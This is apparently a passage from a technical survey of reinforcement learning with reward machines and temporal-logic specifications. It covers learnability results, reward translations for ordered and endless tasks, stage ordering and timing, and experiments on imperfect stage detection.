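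*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that for every discounted reward machine, some transition probabilities make the wrong action optimal, even when the task is only to reach a goal. A designer who knows the states, actions and labels but not the transition probabilities therefore can't choose a reward machine that is sure to work. In the paper's example, one action reaches the goal at once with probability slightly below 1. Another leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with some small probability at each step. Waiting eventually succeeds with probability 1, but if the wait is long enough, discounting makes it worth less than the gamble. The proof doesn't require the machine's memory to be finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

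This result applies to ordinary ordered tasks, since reaching a goal is a task with one stage. Potential-based shaping doesn't help, because it preserves the best policy for the discounted reward, even if that policy crosses the bridge.

Alur and colleagues also show that average reward avoids the problem for reaching a goal. Their machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step from then on. Over an endless run, the average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success. The same scheme works for key, door and goal, with the rewards of 1 starting once the automaton accepts. The reward matches the formula because it repeats, whereas Camacho and colleagues had to add a clause to their coffee formula to prevent repeated rewards.

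### How much experience "eventually" requires

Even with a reward that matches the formula, the agent has to find the best policy from limited experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies when an algorithm can guarantee this, using a standard criterion called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The user picks an error margin ε and a failure probability δ. After N sampled transitions, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment.

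They prove that a formula has this guarantee if and only if it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether the formula is true. "The light is on now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, because an agent that hasn't arrived after a million steps may still arrive later. "Never touch the lava" isn't either, because an agent that has avoided the lava for a million steps may still touch it later.

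A pair of tiny environments shows why "eventually" fails. The agent starts in state *g* and should eventually reach state *h*. It has two actions:

- In one environment, action 1 leads to *h* with probability *p*, and action 2 leads to a dead end *q* with probability *p*. Otherwise the agent stays in *g*.
- In the other environment, the two actions are swapped.

An agent that always takes the right action reaches *h* with probability 1, however small *p* is. But until it has seen at least one move out of *g*, the two environments look identical. Whatever policy it picks, its success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so for ε below one half the policy can be nearly optimal in only one of them. The chance of seeing no move in N tries is (1 − p)ᴺ, and from this Yang and colleagues derive the lower bound

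N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples if *p* is 0.1, about 1,600 if *p* is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if *p* is one in a million. The environment has three states and two actions in each case, so no bound based on the number of states and actions can hold for every *p*. The full proof shows that a similar pair of environments exists for every formula that isn't finitary.

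They also ran existing algorithms on this pair of environments, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. Separately from the training reward, they measured how often the learned policy's probability of satisfying the formula came within 0.1 of the best. For each *p*, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the number of samples needed rose steeply as *p* fell. The algorithms did learn the task, but a user who doesn't know *p* can't tell when to stop training.

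The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for all environments, but an agent may still learn an ordered task quickly in a particular one. Knowing more about the environment can also restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that provides it if the user specifies the smallest transition probability in advance. Another algorithm reports the best error margin it can prove within a time limit, but that margin can be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

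### What a deadline adds

The formula for key, door and goal from the first section has no PAC guarantee because it is not finitary. Adding a time limit, as in "get the key, open the door and reach the goal, in that order, within 200 steps", makes it finitary and gives it that guarantee. A machine can enforce the limit by counting steps in its states or with a clock.

But the deadline is a new requirement, and it can change which policy is best. With a limit of 60 steps, the agent in the bridge example should still take the safe 50-step route. With a limit of 40 steps, the safe route always fails and the agent has to risk the bridge. If the designer had no reason to want the task done in 40 steps, the specification is over-rigid.

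A deadline can also restore the guarantee without helping the agent learn. In the same two environments, if *p* is one in a million and the limit is 200 steps, the right action succeeds with probability 0.0002 and the wrong one with probability 0. For ε = 0.1 both count as nearly optimal, so an algorithm that picks at random meets the standard without learning to tell the two actions apart, which was the hard part of the original task.

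Discounting works like a soft deadline. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 1,000 can add at most 0.004 to the return. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this by showing that an objective has a PAC guarantee if it is uniformly continuous. Roughly, this means that for any chosen tolerance, some fixed number of early steps determines the objective's value to within that tolerance. Discounted return meets this condition, but "eventually" does not. A designer who uses a discount factor or a deadline to get a guarantee therefore also introduces a preference for speed.

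Many training environments already have a deadline. Door Key, for instance, ends the episode after a set number of steps, so the theorem does not rule out a guarantee there. The designer only has to check whether the step limit is part of the task or was added just for convenience in training.

### Tasks that never end

Other translation problems arise only for tasks that never end, such as patrolling a building forever. LTL can express these tasks, and so can ω-regular specifications, a somewhat larger class that covers everything a finite automaton can check on an infinite sequence.

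One common tool is the Rabin automaton, which has pairs of transition sets (B, G). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run uses the transitions in B only finitely often and those in G infinitely often. In 2014 Sadigh and colleagues proposed turning each pair into a reward function with a penalty on B and a bonus on G. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the temporal logic formula with certainty, then for at least one pair and a large enough penalty, the best policy for the reward does so too.

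Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refute this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner, with a good cell to the east, another good cell to the south and a hazard in the opposite corner. It must eventually settle in either good cell forever, and it must never enter the hazard:

(F G east ∨ F G south) ∧ G ¬hazard.

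The agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves along its row or its column, here with probability ½ each. The right policy is to go once and then rest, which always succeeds because both neighbouring cells are good.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for east and one for south, so each reward function pays for only one of the good cells. An agent trained on the reward for east gets nothing for resting in the south cell. If it lands there, it does better to go again, which takes it back to the start half of the time and into the hazard the other half. Its probability *x* of ever settling in the east cell satisfies

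x = ½ + ½ × ½ × x, so x = ⅔.

The reward for south has the same flaw. Whichever reward the designer picks, the policy that maximizes it fails a third of the time, even though another policy never fails.

Their other example has only one pair and no penalties, but the reward still fails because it counts how often good events happen. The agent must visit green cells infinitely often and never enter a blue one. A safe action satisfies this with certainty and earns an average of ½ per step. A risky action earns 1 per step with probability *p* and otherwise leads to failure, so it has the higher average reward whenever *p* is above ½. At *p* = 0.9, the agent accepts a 10% chance of violating the formula to visit green cells more often, even though the formula doesn't require more frequent visits.

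Hahn and colleagues avoid both problems with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton has a single set of accepting transitions, and a run is accepting if it takes transitions from that set infinitely often. "Limit-deterministic" means that the automaton may have a choice of transitions at first but has none once accepting transitions become possible. The agent makes this choice as one of its actions. In the grid, the agent can wait until it has landed in a cell and then commit to staying there, so nobody has to choose between east and south in advance.

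To keep the frequency of accepting transitions from affecting the reward, they add an artificial final state and give reward only for reaching it. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ. A run that keeps making accepting transitions reaches the final state with probability 1, whether it makes one at every step or one in every ten. A run that makes only *k* of them reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is close to 0 if ζ is close enough to 1. They prove that above some threshold for ζ, the best policy for this reward also has the best chance of satisfying the formula. The threshold depends on the unknown environment, but if the formula can be satisfied with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

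In practice ζ can matter even then. In one test, a path with many accepting transitions led to failure and a path with none at first led to success. For low values of ζ, Q-learning didn't distinguish the two paths after 20,000 episodes, and the resulting policy, which mixed them evenly, satisfied the formula half the time. With a higher ζ, the learned policy always satisfied it. A model checker computed these probabilities exactly from a full description of the environment, so they measure satisfaction of the formula, not the reward. The method also turns the original problem into reaching a state, so a learner that discounts still needs a discount factor high enough for that environment.

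Neither counterexample applies to the key, door and goal task. Once its automaton accepts, it stays in its accepting state, so there is no pair to choose and no rate of good events to increase. An endless version, such as repeatedly delivering a key to the goal, could have either problem.

### Average reward for endless tasks

Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL formula has a reward machine that preserves the best policy under average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) answers the question, first proving that a reward without memory is not enough.

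In the example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road it can either stay there (action *a*) or go to the station (action *b*), from which it returns to the road. A correct policy takes *b* once and *a* forever after. Its long-run average reward equals the reward for *a*, because a single detour has no effect on an infinite average. A policy that always takes *a* has the same average, so if the correct policy is optimal, the policy that never visits the station is optimal too. This holds for any reward that depends only on the current transition, even if the designer knows the environment completely.

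A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves this case by giving a reward of 1 per step only in the one-visit state. The general translation is harder because an agent can stay in a part of the environment where it could satisfy the formula without ever doing so. For example, an agent that must visit a room infinitely often could stand next to the door forever. The machine therefore prescribes one action for each state in such a region, chosen so that following these actions satisfies the formula. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them and 0 after a deviation. Since the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records each transition that occurs. When a new one occurs, the machine updates the prescribed actions and cancels the penalty.

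This preserves the best policy for every ω-regular specification, and a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. But the machine can be exponentially large, and it must take the environment's states and actions as input. Most reward machines read only labels, and Alur and colleagues prove that for "infinitely often *b*", no label-only machine works in every environment. The accompanying learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. With probability 1, every policy it returns from some round onward is optimal, but Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that the user can't know when the algorithm has reached that round.

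*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller machine by restricting the tasks and the environments. Adding any finite sequence to the front of a run that satisfies the formula must leave the formula satisfied, and the agent must be able to get from any state of the environment to any other. The machine gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and lets the agent reset the automaton for a penalty. If the penalty is large enough for the environment, the policy that maximizes average reward also satisfies the formula whenever that is possible.

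The ordered task F (key ∧ F (door ∧ F goal)) fits these conditions because an agent that visits the goal too early can still do everything in order afterwards. The conditions exclude the stricter formula that forbids opening the door before having the key, and also a formula that forbids lava. They also exclude an environment where the key can fall down a drain.

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, with the agent learning from a single unbroken run. They tried 200 random settings for each method on each task. On many tasks, no setting of the earlier methods produced a policy that satisfied the formula, while on every task some settings of the new method produced one that satisfied it with certainty. When the agent could restart in episodes, the earlier methods also worked, with similar training times. The new method's advantage therefore matters for agents that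 can't restart, and much less for ordered tasks where the agent trains in episodes.

### Combining a formula with a reward

A designer often wants the agent to satisfy a formula and do well on another measure, such as speed or energy use. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a robot patrols four rooms and earns a reward for each round. A loose electrical wire hangs across the short route. The robot can take a long detour or try to fix the wire, with a 1 in 5 chance of being permanently disabled. Under an ordinary discounted reward machine, the risky repair is optimal because later rounds are shorter.

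The ω-regular reward machine has a set of accepting transitions as well as rewards. The agent must first maximise the probability of using those transitions infinitely often, then maximise discounted reward among the policies that achieve this. The robot learned to take the detour when the formula was "complete rounds forever".

Under this ordering, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent picks *a* or *b* at each step, *a* gives a reward of 1, *b* gives 0, and the formula requires *b* infinitely often. The agent can always increase its return slightly by delaying the first *b* longer, but if it delays forever, it violates the formula. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return can approach at most 100, and an agent that waits 1,000 steps before its first *b* gets more than 99.99.

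Average reward has a similar problem. In an example from Kazemi and colleagues, the agent earns 1 per step in one state but must visit another infinitely often. If it stays *k* steps in the rewarding state between visits, it earns an average of k ÷ (k + 2), so a longer stay is always better. To average 1 while still making the required visits, the agent must keep lengthening its stays, which takes unlimited memory.

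Hahn and colleagues make such a task learnable by converting the formula into a bonus of size *f* and adding it to the ordinary reward. If *f* is large enough, satisfying the formula always takes priority. If it is too small, the agent may accept a lower probability of satisfying the formula to get more ordinary reward. How large *f* must be depends on how much less likely the next-best policy is to satisfy the formula than the best one, which the designer usually doesn't know. In nine case studies, the learned values matched exact calculations on the known environments.

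They also suggest this construction for CoastRunners, with the game score counting only if the boat eventually finishes the race. That would rule out circling the lagoon forever, but "eventually" sets no time limit. If the game had no time limit either, the boat could circle for 1,000 steps, then finish, and still collect almost all of the discounted score available in the lagoon. Preventing this requires a deadline or a reward for finishing early, and the designer then has to decide how fast the boat should be.

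## Experiments on fixed stage order and stage timing

A needless stage order or a badly chosen time limit can change which policy is best, but the proofs don't show how much an agent loses in practice. Researchers have measured some of these losses in small simulated worlds, usually by comparing how many steps different agents take to finish a task.

### Sharing experience between stages

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their whole-task and stage-by-stage methods with a baseline that learns only from the rewards it actually receives. In both of their methods, each step in the environment also updates what the agent has learned about the other stages.

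Besides the running robot HalfCheetah, they used three simulated worlds:

- The office grid has four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail without stepping on a decoration.
- A crafting grid in the style of the game Minecraft has ten tasks, such as making a bridge from wood and iron.
- Water world is a box of coloured balls that drift and bounce. The agent steers a white ball and has to touch the others in a given order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so neural networks replace the table of values.

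In all three worlds, the whole-task method produced the best final policies. The baseline learned slowly in the office grid and made no progress in the crafting grid, where rewards are rarer. On the robot's lap task, it was still no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

Sharing experience helped most when the agent learned several tasks at once, since a step that is useless for one task may be useful for another. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) had tested only this setting in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. Some readers concluded that the approach worked only with multiple tasks, so the later experiments included single tasks. In the office grid, the advantage over the baseline was smaller with a single task but did not disappear.

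The extra updates cost computing time. The table gives the average training time for an agent that learned all the tasks in a world.

| World | Baseline | Whole-task | Stage-by-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting grid | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

For a single task in water world the times were much closer, at 3.1, 3.4 and 3.8 hours.

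A discounted score can make a short delay look like a serious failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a method that finishes in 104 steps when the best policy needs 100. Its average reward per step, the measure they use, is 96% of the best policy's. Its discounted return would be 66% of the best policy's at γ = 0.9 and 41% at γ = 0.8.

All of these scores come from the reward machine, with no separate check of whether the agent completed the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines in general don't stop an agent from finding unintended ways to earn reward. Before the experiment, they also removed every unnecessary ordering from the crafting tasks, which had originally fixed a complete order, such as iron before wood. This avoided over-rigid machines, but the experiment didn't measure how much worse agents would have done with the original orders.

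### Machines built from one plan or from all plans

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, did measure the cost of a fixed order. They start from a planning domain, which lists the high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. In their crafting world, an agent can build a bridge in two ways. For an iron bridge it collects wood and iron and takes them to a factory. For a rope bridge it collects wood and grass and takes them to a toolshed. A planner can turn this information into three kinds of reward machine:

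- A machine built from one sequential plan fixes the whole order, for instance iron, then wood, then factory.
- A machine built from one partial-order plan fixes only the orderings that the preconditions require. The agent can get wood and iron in either order, but needs both before it uses the factory.
- A maximally permissive machine includes every partial-order plan for the goal, so the agent can also choose the rope bridge.

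Each machine gives the agent a reward of -1 for every step before the goal, so the best policy is the fastest one the machine allows. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with grass one square to its left and, to its right, a toolshed one square away, wood at two squares, iron at six and a factory at eight.

| Machine | Fastest run it allows | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| One sequential plan (iron, wood, factory) | 6 right to iron, 4 left to wood, 6 right to factory | 16 |
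| One partial-order plan (iron bridge) | 2 right to wood, 4 right to iron, 2 right to factory | 8 |
| All plans | 1 left to grass, 3 right to wood, 1 left to toolshed | 5 |

Varricchione and colleagues prove that this ranking holds in general. From any starting state, the best policy under the all-plans machine earns at least as much as the best policy under a machine with one partial-order plan. That policy in turn earns at least as much as the best one under a machine with one sequential plan. This is because the more permissive machine allows every run that the stricter one allows.

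The proof's comparison with a sequential plan assumes that this plan is one of the orderings the partial-order plan allows. Otherwise the ranking can fail, because the choice of plan can matter more than whether its order is flexible. In the corridor, a machine that requires grass, wood and toolshed in exactly that order needs 5 steps, while the flexible iron-bridge machine needs 8.

Even the all-plans machine contains only the plans that the planner can find. Varricchione and colleagues call a planning domain adequate for a goal if it can express the goal and if a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest possible steps passes through the stages of some plan in an order that the plan allows. They prove that with an adequate domain, the best policy under the all-plans machine is also the fastest policy overall. If the domain leaves out grass, the planner finds only the iron-bridge plan and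 the guarantee no longer holds. In the corridor, the resulting machine would require 8 steps where 5 are enough.

They tested the machines on three tasks: building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem. Reaching the gold requires a bridge, and mining the gem requires an axe, which the agent makes from a stick and iron. For each task they made ten maps of 41 by 41 squares. They trained a separate agent for each machine on each map for 10 million steps, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps they tested each agent from five fixed starting squares.

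In all three tasks, the all-plans agents ended with the highest rewards, followed by the partial-order agents and then the sequential agents. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was done, so it measures how quickly the agents finished, not how many stages their machines recognised. But the agents also trained on this reward, so it is not a fully independent measure of performance on the true task.

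On one map for the gold-or-gem task, the fastest plan from the agent's starting square was to mine the gem. The all-plans agent and an agent whose machine contained only the gem plan both did this in 60 steps. An agent with the plan to reach the gold by rope bridge took 63 steps. An agent with the iron-bridge plan couldn't complete the task after 10 million training steps.

The ranking theorem doesn't explain that last failure, because it compares the best policies that the machines allow, and the iron-bridge agent may have had a good policy available without finding it. A fixed plan can therefore make an agent take a few extra steps because the route is longer, or make it fail the task because the route is too hard to learn.

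Two features of the experiment favoured the all-plans machine. Varricchione and colleagues chose maps and starting squares so that different plans would be fastest from different places. On the first bridge map, for example, the iron bridge is more convenient from the upper half and the rope bridge from the lower half. They also pooled the results of all the single-plan agents, including those whose plans didn't suit the map. The experiment shows that a fixed plan hurts performance when the best plan depends on where the agent starts, but not how common such tasks are.

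The extra freedom slowed learning, so the all-plans agents took the longest to converge, especially on the gold-or-gem task. The three tasks had only two or three partial-order plans each, with four to seven complete orderings, but the number of partial-order plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. An all-plans machine also grows quickly when many stages can come in any order, because its states record the sequence of the agent's achievements. With ten ingredients it would need nearly 10 million states, although 1,024 would be enough to record which ingredients the agent has. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a varied sample of the plans when there are too many.

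### Plans that leave out side effects

Varricchione and colleagues built their single-plan machines with a method from *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2019). *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) also uses plans to guide a stage-by-stage learner. Each high-level action has its own policy, which runs until that action's end condition holds. With a sequential plan, the agent runs these policies in a fixed order. With a partial-order plan, a higher-level policy learns which of the currently allowed actions to start next.

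They compared the partial-order and sequential plans with ordinary Q-learning and with an unguided stage-by-stage learner, which can start any of the policies at any time. Under their theorem, Q-learning's best policy is expected to rank highest, followed by those of the unguided learner, the partial-order plan and the sequential plan, because each restriction can remove good policies but cannot add any.

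But restrictions also leave the agent less to learn. On the last of four office tasks, the agent with the partial-order plan needed 70,000 training steps to come within about 10 steps of the fastest route. The unguided learner needed at least 1.8 million training steps to do about as well. It later came within 5 steps of the fastest route but did not stabilize within the 5 million training steps available. Q-learning found the fastest route after 3.85 million training steps. Both stage-by-stage learners had an advantage over Q-learning here because they kept the policies they had learned on the three earlier tasks.

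In the crafting world, the sequential plan produced reasonable results after very little training, while the partial-order plan did no better than the unguided learner. The planner's description left out some side effects. For instance, if an agent carrying wood walks across a tool bench, the wood turns into a plank, even if the agent needs it for something else. The ranking theorem assumes that the description has no such errors, so it doesn't apply to this world.

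Illanes and colleagues then added execution monitoring. Working backwards from the last action, the monitor computes what must be true for each remaining part of the plan to reach the goal. The agent continues from the shortest part whose conditions currently hold, so it can skip stages that have become unnecessary and repeat some that it has undone. Monitoring greatly improved the partial-order agent, but the agent still didn't reach high-quality policies.

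The value of a fixed order therefore depends partly on the training budget. If training time is short, a designer may do better with a rigid plan when the agent can learn it in that time but couldn't learn a more permissive one.

### Adding clocks to a reward machine

A plan settles the order of the stages but not their timing. A specification can let the agent move on too early, keep it in a stage too long, or reward it for working at the wrong speed. The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues let a designer control timing through four features:

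- A clock is a number that starts at 0 and increases as time passes. A machine can have several.
- A guard is a condition on the clocks, such as x ≤ 14, that must hold for a transition to happen.
- A reset returns a clock to 0 during a transition, so the machine can measure the time since the previous stage.
- A delay action lets the agent choose how long to wait before it acts.

The machine gives a reward for each transition and can also penalize waiting. In the worked example, an agent moves from state s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. It receives a reward of 5 for reaching s₁ and 10 for reaching s₃. The waiting penalty per unit of time is 2 in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. Each move takes one unit of time, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

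Roy and colleagues compare two runs that each wait two units in s₀. One run later waits one more unit in s₁, and the other does so in s₂.

| Part of the run | Extra wait in s₁ | Extra wait in s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in s₀, then move to s₁ | 5 − 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.20 | 5 − 2 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.20 |
| Move to s₂ | 0.9³ × (0 − 1) = −0.73 | 0.9³ × 0 = 0 |
| Move to s₃ | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
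| Discounted return | about 6.4 | about 5.1 |

Both runs pass through the same states in the same order and finish at time 6. An ordinary reward machine would treat them as the same run.

Their experiments used two standard test environments. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination, in some versions passing through a green location on the way. In Frozen Lake, it visits three goals in order on ice with ten holes, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. They averaged the results over ten runs of up to 300,000 steps. Agents earned more reward and finished sooner when they also used each real step to learn about other possible waits and clock readings.

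Adding clocks makes the learning problem much larger. In one Taxi task, 500 environment states and 5 machine states became 127,500 combined states with whole-number clocks, and more than 23 million with continuous time. The agents visited fewer than 3,000 of these states, so learning still took under two minutes.

The choice between whole-number and continuous time can decide whether a task is possible. In another of their examples, the agent must wait more than 0 but less than 1 unit before its first move. A wait of 0.1 gives a return of 11.13, while waits of 0 and 1 give about −3.7 and −4.1. The agent can't meet this condition with a whole-number clock. It can with continuous time, but it has no best policy, because a shorter wait is always slightly better until it reaches 0 and breaks the condition. In the experiments, the continuous-time method often did better on tasks that needed long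 waits.

Agents with timed machines also earned more reward than agents with ordinary reward machines, but the latter had no delay actions. So the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the clocks in the specification and how much from the agent's ability to wait.

A third experiment tested whether rewards for each stage help with a timed task. The taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach the green location within the next 15 and finish the trip within another 15. With a single reward at the end, the agent failed to learn the whole task reliably. With rewards for each stage, it learned to meet the time conditions one by one and eventually completed the trip. Roy and colleagues also counted how many conditions the agents met. This count is separate from the reward, but both come from the same specification. No measure in these experiments could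 show that a time condition was wrong.

### Moving on too early

An untimed stage ends as soon as its condition holds. This works in a room where nothing else moves, but not when the agent has to wait for something. For example, if an agent must cross a gap on a moving platform, and its stages are to reach the edge and then step forward, it may step forward before the platform arrives.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) studies this problem in agents whose higher level chooses subgoals and whose lower level learns to reach them. In the untimed version, the lower level gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the subgoal, so it becomes faster during training. For example, a series of subgoals that brings a tennis racket to the ball at the right moment will bring it there too early once the lower level speeds up. The higher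 level then has to find a new series, and this can continue until the lower level stops improving.

A timed subgoal specifies both a target and when the agent should be there. The lower level earns a reward of 1 only if it is at the target when the time runs out, so arriving early has no advantage. The higher level gets control back at that moment, however fast the lower level has become. Gürtler and colleagues prove that this removes the problem if the rest of the environment moves independently of the agent and the training data records the targets the agent actually reached. Their practical algorithm departs slightly from these conditions because the higher level also has to learn which targets are out of reach.

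They compared timed and untimed subgoals in three new environments where timing matters:

- In Platforms, the agent must start a platform moving at the right moment so that it can use it later. With timed subgoals it succeeded in about 86% of episodes, against about 40% with untimed ones. Allowing the untimed method more subgoals raised its success rate only to about 50%.
- In Drawbridge, a ship that can't brake has to set its sails so that it passes a bridge just after it opens. The timed method learned when to set sail. The untimed method couldn't reproduce the necessary wait, and did worse than an agent with no subgoals that set sail immediately.
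- In Tennis2D, a robot arm has to return a ball to a target area. The timed method succeeded about 40% of the time after 20 million steps. The untimed method returned a few balls early in training and then got worse as its lower level became faster.

The success rates for Platforms and Tennis2D measure how often the agent reached the goal in the environment, not how many subgoals it reached. Most results come from 30 runs per method, but success rates on these two tasks varied widely between runs. The Tennis2D averages exclude 5 untimed runs and 25 runs without subgoals because training became unstable.

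In these experiments the agent chose its own subgoals, whereas a designer's reward machine keeps the same stages throughout training. With a fixed machine, a whole-task learner can learn to wait before triggering the next stage if it can observe the platform and the stage rewards don't make hurrying worthwhile. A stage-by-stage learner is at greater risk of triggering the next stage too early, because its policies are all trained to finish as soon as possible.

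A stage can also end too early because its condition is too weak, even when the detector works perfectly. One office plan in Illanes and colleagues has the stages "get coffee", "get mail", "deliver coffee" and "deliver mail", and both delivery stages end when the robot is at the office. The robot is already there after delivering the coffee, so the last stage ends immediately. This does no harm because the robot hands over everything it carries on arrival. If handing over the mail took a separate action, the plan would finish with the mail undelivered, but their experiments didn't include such a case.

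### Holding a stage too long

The opposite error is to stay on a stage too long. Gürtler and colleagues saw this when they tried a simpler way to add time to the untimed method, which was to include the time since the start of the episode in both the agent's observations and its subgoals. A subgoal might then be to stand at the edge at step 50. This made performance on Platforms worse, because an agent that missed step 50 kept pursuing a subgoal it could no longer achieve until it had used up its allowed actions. Their own method instead counts down the remaining time and chooses a new subgoal at zero, even if the agent missed the old one.

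The classical remedy is older. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) describe a multi-step skill as an option, which consists of a policy, a set of states where it can start and a rule for when it ends. Normally an agent follows an option until that rule applies. They let it reconsider at every step by comparing two values:

- Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing with option *o* in state *s* and then following the usual policy for choosing options.
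- V(s) is the expected return from choosing a new option in *s* according to the same policy.

If Q(s, o) < V(s), the agent interrupts the option and chooses again. They prove that this never lowers the expected return, and that it raises it from any state where an interruption might follow. In outline, the agent gains at the first interruption even if it never interrupts again, and the same argument applies to every later option.

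In the first example, an agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for a landmark. If the agent must reach each landmark before switching controllers, its best route takes 600 steps. If it can interrupt a controller early, it cuts corners and takes 474. The best route without landmarks takes 425, so interruption removes 126 of the 175 extra steps with little added computation.

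The second example shows why a strict end condition adds steps. One controller moves a mass from position 0 to position 1, and another moves it from any position above 0.5 to position 2. Each ends only when the mass is almost exactly at its target and almost at rest. Without interruption, the mass has to brake at position 1 and speed up again, which takes more than 200 steps. With interruption, the second controller takes over while the mass is still moving, and the whole movement takes 121 steps.

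*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, presents a basic theorem about the gains from switching between existing controllers. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption to the average-reward setting, which suits tasks that never end.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the two values exactly. An agent with only learned estimates of them could interrupt a good option by mistake. Interruption also can't correct a specification that requires an unnecessary stop. If a reward machine advances only when the agent reaches each landmark, cutting a corner leaves the machine in its old state, and the agent earns nothing at the goal. The values include that loss, so the agent goes all the way to the landmark. Interruption wouldn't help the running robot that overshoots its turning points either, because the robot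 does have to reach each point and loses time by arriving too fast.

### Deadlines and payments for time

Timing can also go wrong when every stage starts and ends correctly but the rewards favour the wrong speed. The evidence for this is proofs and worked examples, such as the 40-step limit that forces an agent onto a weak bridge.

Charging for time can make an agent avoid finishing. Illanes and colleagues point out that if every step has a cost and future costs are discounted, the agent may prefer to pay a small cost forever. At γ = 0.9 and a cost of 1 per step, an endless wait costs only

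1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If the only way to the goal carries an immediate penalty of 12, the agent will stay where it is. Without discounting, the total penalty for waiting forever is unlimited, so the agent finishes whenever some policy is certain to reach the goal. A time limit can bring the problem back because, like discounting, it limits the total penalty for waiting.

The timed reward machines of Roy and colleagues can favour delay in a less obvious way. Their formula discounts the reward for a move from the moment the agent chooses the wait and the move together, not from the moment it moves. In the worked example, both runs reach s₃ at time 6, but the reward of 10 is discounted to 5.90 if the extra wait is in s₁ and to 6.56 if it is in s₂. The high penalty for waiting in s₂ hides this difference. If the penalty were 1 in both states, the run with the extra wait in s₂ would have a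 return of about 7.1, and the other would still have 6.4. An agent would then learn to put off its waiting until the last stage, although this does not help with the task.

A machine that rewards the agent for waiting gives it a more direct incentive to delay. Roy and colleagues prove that limiting the length of each wait never lowers a run's return if waiting is always penalized and the remaining return is always positive. If a stage rewards waiting instead, the limit can lower the return, because the agent would gain by staying longer.

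Their experiments included deadlines and minimum waits, but none tested whether changing a deadline made the agents reckless or slow. A direct test would train agents on the same task with several deadlines, then measure how reliably each agent completes the task without a deadline.

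## Experiments with unreliable detection of stage completion

The agents in the ordering and timing experiments received correct labels. Outside a simulator, the labelling function is sometimes wrong, and a reward machine can be no more accurate than its labels, even if the stages are carefully chosen.

A single labelling error can spoil the rest of an episode. Suppose an agent in Door Key has the key and is still walking towards the door when the labelling function wrongly outputs *door*. The machine from *ARM-FM* gives a reward of 0.3 and moves to u₂, where the only remaining subgoal is to reach the goal. A policy trained on correct labels heads for the goal when the machine is in u₂, so the agent walks up to a shut door and may never open it. Correct labels on later steps don't help, because no transition leads from u₂ back to u₁. A false *key* does less damage, since this machine returns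 from u₁ to u₀ on the next label without *key*.

Such errors can mislead the agent about which stage it has reached. If the same labels also determine the training reward, the agent can earn reward for work it hasn't done, and training then favours behaviour that produces more errors. An experiment can reveal this second problem only if the detector sets the reward and task performance is measured without it.

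### Mistaking pyrite for gold

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the first problem in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, using a setting they call a noisy reward machine environment. The agents can't see the true labels and have to estimate the current stage with an imperfect detector, such as a sensor or a neural network. The training reward still comes from the true labels, so agents get no reward for detector errors.

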